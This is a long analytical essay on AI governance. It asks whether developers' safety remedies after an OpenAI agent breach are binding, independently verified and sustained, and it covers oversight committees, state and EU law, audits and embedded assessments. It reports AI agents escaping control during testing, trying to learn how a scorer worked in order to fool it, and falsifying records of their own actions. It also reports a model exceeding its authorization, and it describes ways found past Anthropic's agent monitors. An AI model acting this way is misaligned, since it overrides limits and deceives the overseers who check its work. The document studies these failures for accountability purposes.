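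The claim about safety teams is much weaker. The summary of *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI has dissolved four of them since the restructuring, but the full text says this happened over about two years, and two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. It cites a careers blog for the count. Not For Private Gain's review describes significant turnover among safety staff and notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face breach, but departures don't establish that a team was dissolved.

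The report card is also slightly wrong about staffing. It says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum actually requires the company to provide whatever the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The concern about staffing is still sound. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. Taylor testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". A committee in this position has to rely on the company's staff to tell it what is wrong with the company's models.

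OpenAI's account is more favourable. Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, caused other delays by asking for more data, and met no pushback. OpenAI also said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the time of the deal, CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would preserve the foundation's independence and got no reply. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is still not public.

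### Who decided on the August 2026 pause

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work while it put stricter safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

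The pause and the delay to Astra were still in effect on August 26, when Axios covered OpenAI's technical report. Two days later OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and by mid-September it had released Astra models.

The public accounts present the pause as the company's own decision under its framework. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, subject to oversight by the board's committee. The committee could probably have ordered the pause itself, since its power under the memorandum to require safeguards is not limited to releases. It is not known whether the committee played any part. Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in September and found little about how the committee had used its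 powers beyond Kolter's testimony.

OpenAI seems to have had the power to end the pause as well. The Preparedness Framework called for development to stop at the critical level, but it did not yet list the safeguards that would let work resume. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model got that far. It therefore chose the safeguards during the pause and judged for itself when it had met them. Not For Private Gain called these measures improvised but credited OpenAI for announcing that it would update the framework.

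OpenAI accepted a real disadvantage by pausing with competitors close behind, which is good evidence that its leaders took the risk seriously in August. But the pause does little to show that anyone had binding authority, because outsiders can see that authority at work only when a company's leaders want to go ahead and someone else stops them.

A month later, OpenAI chose not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". After the sycophancy failure in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and here it publicly did so. This is some evidence that its internal processes have changed, but it adds little evidence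 that anyone has binding authority to enforce the fix, because OpenAI again described the choice as its own.

### What a rarely used veto means

If a committee has never refused a launch, that doesn't show whether it has the power to. Staff may hold back weak models because they expect a refusal, or the committee may see all the evidence and agree with the company. The committee may also be unable to refuse, like the one in the constructed example.

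OpenAI's committee has done a little more than that, given the two delays. But Kolter described the delays as "requested", so the company may have been free to decline. Their dates and the reasons for them are not public, and both may have come before the memorandum. Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee, or because the delays made little difference to them.

Internal records could separate the explanations.

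- *Deterrence*: launch plans and emails from before the reviews would show teams adding safeguards, or dropping a release, because they expected the committee to object.
- *Agreement*: minutes would show that members had the full test results in good time, questioned them and gave reasons for approving.
- *Weakness*: papers would have arrived after the company had fixed the launch date, requests for data would have gone unanswered, or members would have withdrawn objections although nothing about the model had changed.

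The most useful records would be those on launches that OpenAI's own safety staff advised against. If the committee approved most of those without giving a reason, the most likely explanation would be that the committee is weak. OpenAI could answer part of the question without opening its files by publishing how many launches the committee reviewed, delayed or approved with conditions. Not For Private Gain asked for such an account in the annual public report that the memorandum requires.

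### Three outside sources of force

A developer's own committee can fail because the people who appoint it change their minds. Outside the company, a negotiated agreement, a state law and European law can each make a fix enforceable. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers the largest frontier developers. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the European Union, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

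| | OpenAI memorandum | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Keep a committee with power to halt releases; put the mission first on safety | Publish a safety framework and follow it; do not mislead the public about catastrophic risks | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; following the voluntary code is one way to show compliance |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | California's attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
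| Penalty | None specified; a court could order compliance | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| Enforcement to date | No public ruling on a breach | Two public allegations against OpenAI; no known penalty | Power to fine dates only from August 2026 |

The memorandum is the most specific of the three because it names a committee and a power, but it binds only OpenAI. If Anthropic or Google failed in a similar way, the attorney general would have nothing comparable to enforce.

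SB 53 also covers those companies, but it mostly holds each one to its own promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and lists the omissions, including the rule that development stops when a model reaches the critical level. On that reading, OpenAI could have continued with Astra in August without breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces. A law of this type gives developers a reason to promise less, since they can be fined only for breaking promises they have made.

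The fine is also small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The allegations so far come from outside groups. One concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and OpenAI disputed it. The other came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of releasing Astra models without risk assessments the company had committed to publish, including one on loss of control.

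European law has the strongest powers on paper. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents, and its power to restrict or recall a model meets Rost's test of outside authority to halt a system. But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an internal model mainly drove the Hugging Face breach. Developers that sign the code, as OpenAI has, agree to manage risks during development as well, but signing is voluntary.

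California's attorney general has meanwhile turned to older laws. On November 16, 2026, he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state law on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. The orders matter most for remediation because, if he wins them, a judge could punish OpenAI for contempt if it later dropped the changes they require, and neither the company's managers nor the foundation's board could prevent that.

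The suit also shows how much an outside enforcer depends on information. The memorandum requires OpenAI to make senior people available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and to keep the office informed about its operations. Yet the attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public material and redacted messages. According to the suit, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these claims. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and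 that OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general. If the allegations are right, the meetings did not give the attorney general the information he needed, and his power to go to court was less useful than it seemed in 2025.

### Whether binding a fix early freezes a bad one

Binding authority can also make a mistake permanent. A binding rule written while Nelson's factory team was still wrong about the cause would have kept needless controls in place. The risk is greater for AI developers, because their models change every few months and a safeguard that suits today's agents may soon be useless. A company that expects a court or regulator to hold it to the first fix it proposes may also prefer to make a vague commitment.

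In reply, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. OpenAI also asked California in August 2026 to add requirements to SB 53, although Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected mixed motives. The reply addresses timing, since a first rule can be modest if better ones follow, but it doesn't settle who may change the rule or whether they may also weaken it.

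A stronger reply is to bind the decision-maker and leave the method open. The memorandum does this by prescribing no test or security measure and letting the committee demand whatever a particular model needs. The drawback is that everything then depends on the committee's independence, staff and information, the parts of OpenAI's arrangement that outsiders know least about.

Rules could also let a developer tighten a safeguard on its own but require an outsider's consent to loosen it. The developer could still remove a bad fix once an outsider agreed that it was bad. California does not require such consent. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and under the memorandum, the foundation only has to give notice before it weakens the committee.

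## Whether independent people can verify the fix

Someone with the power to enforce a fix still has to find out whether the company carried it out and whether it works. A fix meets the third criterion, independent verification, if people outside the company's control could tell whether it had failed. Whether an outside group could catch a bad fix depends on the terms of its review, as Facebook's privacy assessments showed in the 2010s. A developer can therefore seem to meet the criterion by inviting a respected group, even if the terms would keep that group from catching a failure.

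### Why Facebook's assessor reported effective controls

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

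In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of users' privacy. But Facebook had learned in December 2015, ten months into that period, that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that 87 million people might have been affected. This became a public scandal only in March 2018.

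The public versions of PwC's reports are heavily redacted, so part of the explanation is inference, but PwC's method explains a good deal. Facebook's managers wrote a description of their controls, and PwC based its opinion on that description. It tested whether the controls operated as described, by methods such as interviewing staff and inspecting documents. If Facebook had no control for some risk, PwC had nothing to mark as failed. In a 2018 paper for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the lawyer Megan Gray similarly wrote that people called these reviews audits, but they could rest largely on the company's own assertions.

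Facebook's platform had also allowed the quiz to collect its data, since apps could then gather information about a user's friends. Passing the data on broke Facebook's rules for developers. But the FTC alleged in 2019 that Facebook had relied on developers agreeing to those rules, without first screening the developers, and had let a developer's financial value to the company influence enforcement. An assessor could confirm that the rules existed and that developers had accepted them, but would have had to find out what some developers did with the data to learn whether the rules worked.

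Unfavourable findings could also go unpublished. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how two device makers used its data. PwC still gave a favourable overall opinion, and the public version of the report omitted the finding.

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook imposed a $5 billion penalty and changed the assessor's job. The assessor now had to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely primarily on what managers asserted. The order barred Facebook from misleading the assessor, let the FTC remove the assessor, and required the assessor to report every quarter to a new privacy committee of the board. In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta,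 called the FTC's action a political stunt. The new terms made it harder for an assessor to pass the programme on the company's word, but they may not fully explain the findings, because the assessing firm and the programme had also changed.

### Five questions about a reviewer

PwC was independent in the ordinary sense, since Facebook did not own it or employ its staff. Five more specific questions are more useful for judging what a review could have found.

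- *Who chooses the reviewer?* A company that can pick its reviewer, and decline to invite it back, has some influence over it even if nobody mentions the fact.
- *Who pays?* This includes computing power, office space and the prospect of future work, as well as fees.
- *Who sets the scope?* A reviewer who may look only at July cannot report what went wrong in May.
- *What can the reviewer see?* Live systems and complete records are better evidence than a selection the company has prepared.
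- *Who controls publication?* The company may have good reasons to remove secrets, but readers need to know whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

The 2019 order mostly improved the scope of the assessment and the evidence behind it. Scope and evidence probably matter more than whether the reviewer is paid, because a paid reviewer who can test anything is more useful than an unpaid one who sees only what the company selects.

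A reviewer can also confirm that a fix exists without learning whether it works. Take the developer that promised to block the release of any model that had not undergone a biological weapons test. A reviewer can confirm that the block exists by reading the code or asking to see it. To find out whether it works, the reviewer would try to release an untested model, and would run the test on a model known to be dangerous.

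In an exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. A check that monitoring existed would have passed, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that METR found several ways past it. Changing one software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent launches, unmonitored. Simple tricks for deceiving the monitors also worked very reliably.

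### What each form of checking can find

Outsiders can learn about a fix from the company alone, from reviewers it invites, from assessors who work inside it, or from inspectors it must admit.

| Form | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Failures the company knows about and chooses to publish | Failures it has not noticed or leaves out |
| Invited review | Bad behaviour in the models or records the company supplies | Weak internal processes; problems outside the sample |
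| Embedded assessment | Gaps in live safeguards; differences between written policy and daily practice | Anything outside the agreed scope; changes after the assessors leave |
| Inspection required by law | The same, including things the company would rather not show | Problems the inspectors lack the skill or staff to recognise |

Outside review of AI models has usually been by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups testing early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against the people they serve. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment in which Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with other recent OpenAI models.

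Tests like this can show that retraining has changed how a model behaves in the situations tested, but they provide little evidence about a company's internal safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but the facts support it. An internal prototype mainly drove the breach, so a reviewer who tested only models due for release would not have seen the prototype.

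Invited reviews can also cover a company's practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote each developer a private report. This kind of review shows far more about a company than a model test does, but the developers still approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

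Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They recommend that it run continuously, because a finding about this month's monitoring may be out of date next month. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, and the company would say which recommendations it accepts. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators may see trade secrets, a damaging finding may create legal trouble, and staff have to spend time helping. Those are real reasons for a company to want limits, though banks, food producers and drug makers already undergo on-site inspection.

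Nuclear power has the strongest inspection rules. US regulations, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent, give government inspectors stationed at a reactor the same immediate access as regular plant employees. They also forbid the operator's staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. No AI developer is subject to comparable rules. Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to retain an outside auditor every year, but that auditor's position would be closer to PwC's than to a nuclear inspector's.

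### Six days at OpenAI

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach was an invited investigation with some features of an embedded one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

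OpenAI invited the reviewers and set the dates they could study, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records they saw came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. These questions did not cover the first sightings of the message board in May, the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the records.

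The reviewers could not query the model behind most of the activity, including 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in their largest set. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the reviewers could not test how it would behave in other conditions. They also had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set.

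The reviewers' understanding of the incident depended heavily on how complete their set of transcripts was. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied every transcript that a simple search linked to the main message board. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as writing that the reviewers' understanding of what the agents were trying to do had "shifted greatly" on that last visit. If the review had ended after the two days first planned, the same reviewers would have been just as independent, but their account of the incident would have been worse.

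The researchers checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. An outsider could check a company's fix in much the same way, by starting from a record of events and seeing whether the files supplied account for them.

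Most transcripts were extremely long, so the reviewers handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach. The reviewers warned that these agents made errors and showed poor judgement, and said they had probably not caught every mistake.

### What the review added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and explains how its staff responded. The outside review mainly adds detail about the agents' behaviour. It counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. It also found that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

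Its most useful finding for judging remediation is the agents' motive. The reviewers concluded that the agents could already generate the answers to the cybersecurity test and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. If it had been, storing the answers more securely might have removed the cause, but that would have done little about agents looking for a way to make cheating pass as honest work.

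In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a long commentary on both reports, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered, and found the outside report far more revealing. That is one blogger's reaction, but Forlini made a more concrete comparison, noticing that OpenAI left the prompt it gave the agents out of its report. The agents' prompts and instructions were among the topics of the reviewers' seven questions.

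None of this verified the fix, because doing so was outside the review's scope. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims. OpenAI says it also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes. Advisers who help design a remedy are not well placed to judge it afterwards, even if their work was careful.

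OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. This disclosure is a useful safeguard because it lets readers see where the evidence is thinner.

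Even an unpaid reviewer can depend on the company it reviews, and no contract removes the pressure this creates. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

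Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company had decided who investigated and what they saw. Cotra said after publication that the world should not have to rely on companies volunteering for outside investigation.

### OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside OpenAI. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles included time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this time because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. But readers may then first hear of a problem when the company can already call it solved, so a good report would include the original finding and whether the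 assessor retested it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors. Two of them had published fairly detailed terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
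| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

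METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial, error and reward. METR can examine saved versions of the model and the run's monitoring records, and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

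Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But helping to debug training is a different job from telling the public whether a fix works, even if it is useful.

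Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, stated that Transluce's access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

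Under Apollo's terms, if someone whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer at the developer with the release block tells an assessor that a manager switched the block off for two weeks in March. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor would look for the change in the software logs. If the agreed access covered the logs, the assessor could publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise, the assessor would have to ask the company to confirm the engineer's account. If the company declined, the report could say that it had refused an attestation and explain how this limited the conclusions, but could not pass on what the engineer had said.

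The attestation rule lets the company withhold the kind of evidence that most often shows a gap between policy and practice. The reason for the rule is respectable, since employees can be mistaken and an assessor should not publish gossip, but a less restrictive right of reply would deal with much of that risk.

### Whether OpenAI narrowed its promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, under the White House Accord, and did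 not mention Altman's.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

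The critics are right about the current terms, and Transluce's own description mostly supports them. OpenAI's point about standards is only partly convincing. No settled industry practice existed, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already outlined minimum conditions for credible assessments, and Transluce plans to use them to document its own terms. It also seems fair to call the programme a first stage, since Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

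By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about whether Apollo was getting even the access it had announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already judged the terms too weak for an embedded evaluation to be credible. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the claim about scope a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the agreement. If Meinke is right, Apollo could not answer most of the questions it set out in November, which covered safety tests and the use of models inside OpenAI as well as training.

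The assessors had reasons to accept. Transluce gets information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and expects the pilot to help build a larger programme. It is taking no payment, and will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. With this right, even a restricted assessment can inform readers, because a refusal becomes public. Meinke's complaint is an early sign that assessors will speak up about the limits on their work.

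Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases, and can take disputes directly to the committee. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which is otherwise a serious gap because an internal-only model drove the Hugging Face breach. The public still has to trust the committee to act on the findings.

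The four assessments appear to cover only part of OpenAI's August plan. METR's planned test of monitors is relevant to the expanded monitoring, and its study of the large training run could show whether the changes to training reduced bad behaviour. None of the four appears to cover the isolation and network controls, which are the plan's strongest measures, or the unfinished protocol for escalating concerns, which is its weakest. As of September, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of security controls anywhere. Developers may resist one because the assessors would see exactly how the controls work.

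### Anthropic's pledge by the same tests

Anthropic was first to promise embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to them as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. He promised an ongoing arrangement, which is longer than OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months.

There is less to say about delivery. The March exercise came before the pledge and was smaller than any of OpenAI's pilots with published terms. One person spent three weeks on part of one monitoring system. The exercise tested whether the monitors covered the agents' activity and caught bad behaviour, but METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff acted on the alerts, the step that failed at OpenAI on June 27. The exercise had two strengths: the METR researcher attacked working safeguards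 before an incident had exposed them, and METR published weaknesses embarrassing to Anthropic.

In November METR also published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, which NPR says prompted concern in the field. Anthropic therefore does allow outsiders to publish uncomfortable conclusions. But NPR cites the report as an example of the outside evaluation that companies already allowed, not as part of the promised programme.

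Anthropic does not appear to have published terms for the ongoing arrangement that would let anyone compare its access, redaction or employee rules with OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders should treat the pledge as undelivered, as OpenAI's was between September and November. OpenAI's narrower programme is easier to check now because its assessors have said what they can and cannot do. Anthropic could make a modest start by letting METR repeat the March attacks on its current monitors, which would show whether the weaknesses METR found are still fixed.

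## Whether the fix is kept up release after release

A fix meets the fourth criterion, sustained updating, when a developer adopts a practice after criticism and then keeps it up whenever its promise calls for it, without needing new criticism. A developer that promised a system card with every model has to publish one at each release, and a developer that promised to monitor its agents has to do so in each new training run. The practice can't depend on new criticism because a company that publishes only when a journalist complains will stop when journalists lose interest.

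### Why disclosure is the easiest fix to check

Nobody outside OpenAI can see whether its staff paused a run within 30 minutes of an alert. But outsiders can check for themselves whether a company has published what it promised, such as system cards, test scores or, in xAI's case, the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok. These documents are usually dated, and web archives keep copies of earlier versions.

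Developers also know that outsiders can see whether they publish, so a perfect publication record is only weak evidence about alerts, staffing or anything else inside the company. A poor record is more informative, because publishing is one of the easier promises to keep.

On May 14, 2025, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores for its models. OpenAI acknowledged on the page (*Safety evaluations hub*, 2025) that its system cards already included these tests. The o3 system card, published before the hub opened, reported both of the hub's tests for harmful content. OpenAI could therefore build the page largely from results it already had. The new part was the promise to keep the scores current, and nobody could judge in May 2025 whether OpenAI would do so.

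### Coverage, lag and content

Three measures turn a publication record into something an outsider can compare over time:

- *Coverage* is the share of releases that have a safety document.
- *Lag* is the number of days from a release to its document.
- *Content* is whether the document still reports the same tests.

Suppose the developer that missed its biological weapons test promises a system card with every release, and makes eight releases over the next two years. Six get a card, after 0, 0, 2, 10, 22 and 40 days, and two never do. Coverage is 75%, and the median lag of the six cards is 6 days, halfway between 2 and 10.

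The 6-day figure leaves out the two worst cases, the releases with missing cards. An outsider can include them without inventing dates by counting each missing card as later than all the others. The median of all eight releases is then 16 days, halfway between 10 and 22. This is fairer because the developer can't improve the figure by publishing less, as the table shows.

| | Coverage | Median lag, published cards only | Median lag, missing cards counted as latest |
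|---|---|---|---|
| Six cards published | 75% | 6 days | 16 days |
| The 40-day card never published | 62.5% | 2 days | 16 days |

By the first method, the developer looks three times as fast for having withheld a card.

The second method can be unfair to recent releases, since a model released last week may still get its card. One remedy is to count only releases that are at least two months old. If at least half the releases have no card, the median can't be given in days, and the outsider can report only coverage. Days should be counted from when the public can first use the model, whatever the developer calls that stage.

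Checking content takes more work, because an outsider would have to list the tests in the first document after the promise and look for each of them in the later ones. Headings are a poor guide because they vary so much. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documents for five leading models and 100 models on Hugging Face, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels. They also scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, so cost is no obstacle to checking. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety, so those are sensible topics to check first.

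A company can publish a full document without being careful. Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI at about 80% on their scale. Seven months later, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F overall and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Coverage also depends on an accurate count of releases. A developer can retrain a model or change its filters and instructions while keeping its name, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied such changes at nine developers that sell access to models through an API, an interface for other software. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety document. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but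 has replaced the model behind it several times. A coverage figure therefore applies only to releases known to outsiders, and counting undisclosed updates could only lower it.

### OpenAI's hub and the site that followed it

OpenAI opened the hub in response to claims that it wasn't taking safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. On the hub's page, OpenAI promised to update the scores "periodically". *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the company intended to do so with "major model updates".

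OpenAI updated its safety evaluations hub after May 2025. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outside tutorial online by February 2026, describes a newer set of harmful-content tests and a revised factual quiz, neither of which was in the hub's May 2025 text. But the hub showed only a single "last updated" date, so each update would have erased the previous date. Measuring the hub's coverage and lag would require a series of archived copies showing when each model first appeared.

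Dated copies kept by ConductAtlas show that by May 2026, OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to a newer site, the Deployment Safety Hub, which collects system cards. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that this site replaced the 2025 hub, so someone who checked only the old address might conclude that the practice had lapsed.

OpenAI's newer site is better than the older one in most respects. Each card has its own publication date, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log. The site also covers more than flagship launches. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026, and the company published three more cards or addenda that month, including the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model.

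Scores now seem harder to compare across models. The 2025 hub let readers compare models side by side, and OpenAI presented it as a place for scores "on an ongoing basis", whereas system cards describe a model at launch. A reader who wants to follow one test over time now has to open each card. On balance, OpenAI has still kept up the practice and extended it.

An index page can also make a published document look withdrawn. ConductAtlas recorded that several system cards disappeared from the list on OpenAI's safety page around September 2026, when the company added a "Load more" button. A document whose link has moved behind a button may still be published, so an outsider should look for the document itself before recording a gap.

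The measures work better on OpenAI's individual cards than on the old hub. The table covers six releases from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Release | Safety document | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Update to ChatGPT's default model, October 3, 2025 | Addendum, October 27 | 24 days |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | System card update | 0 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | None of its own | Missing |
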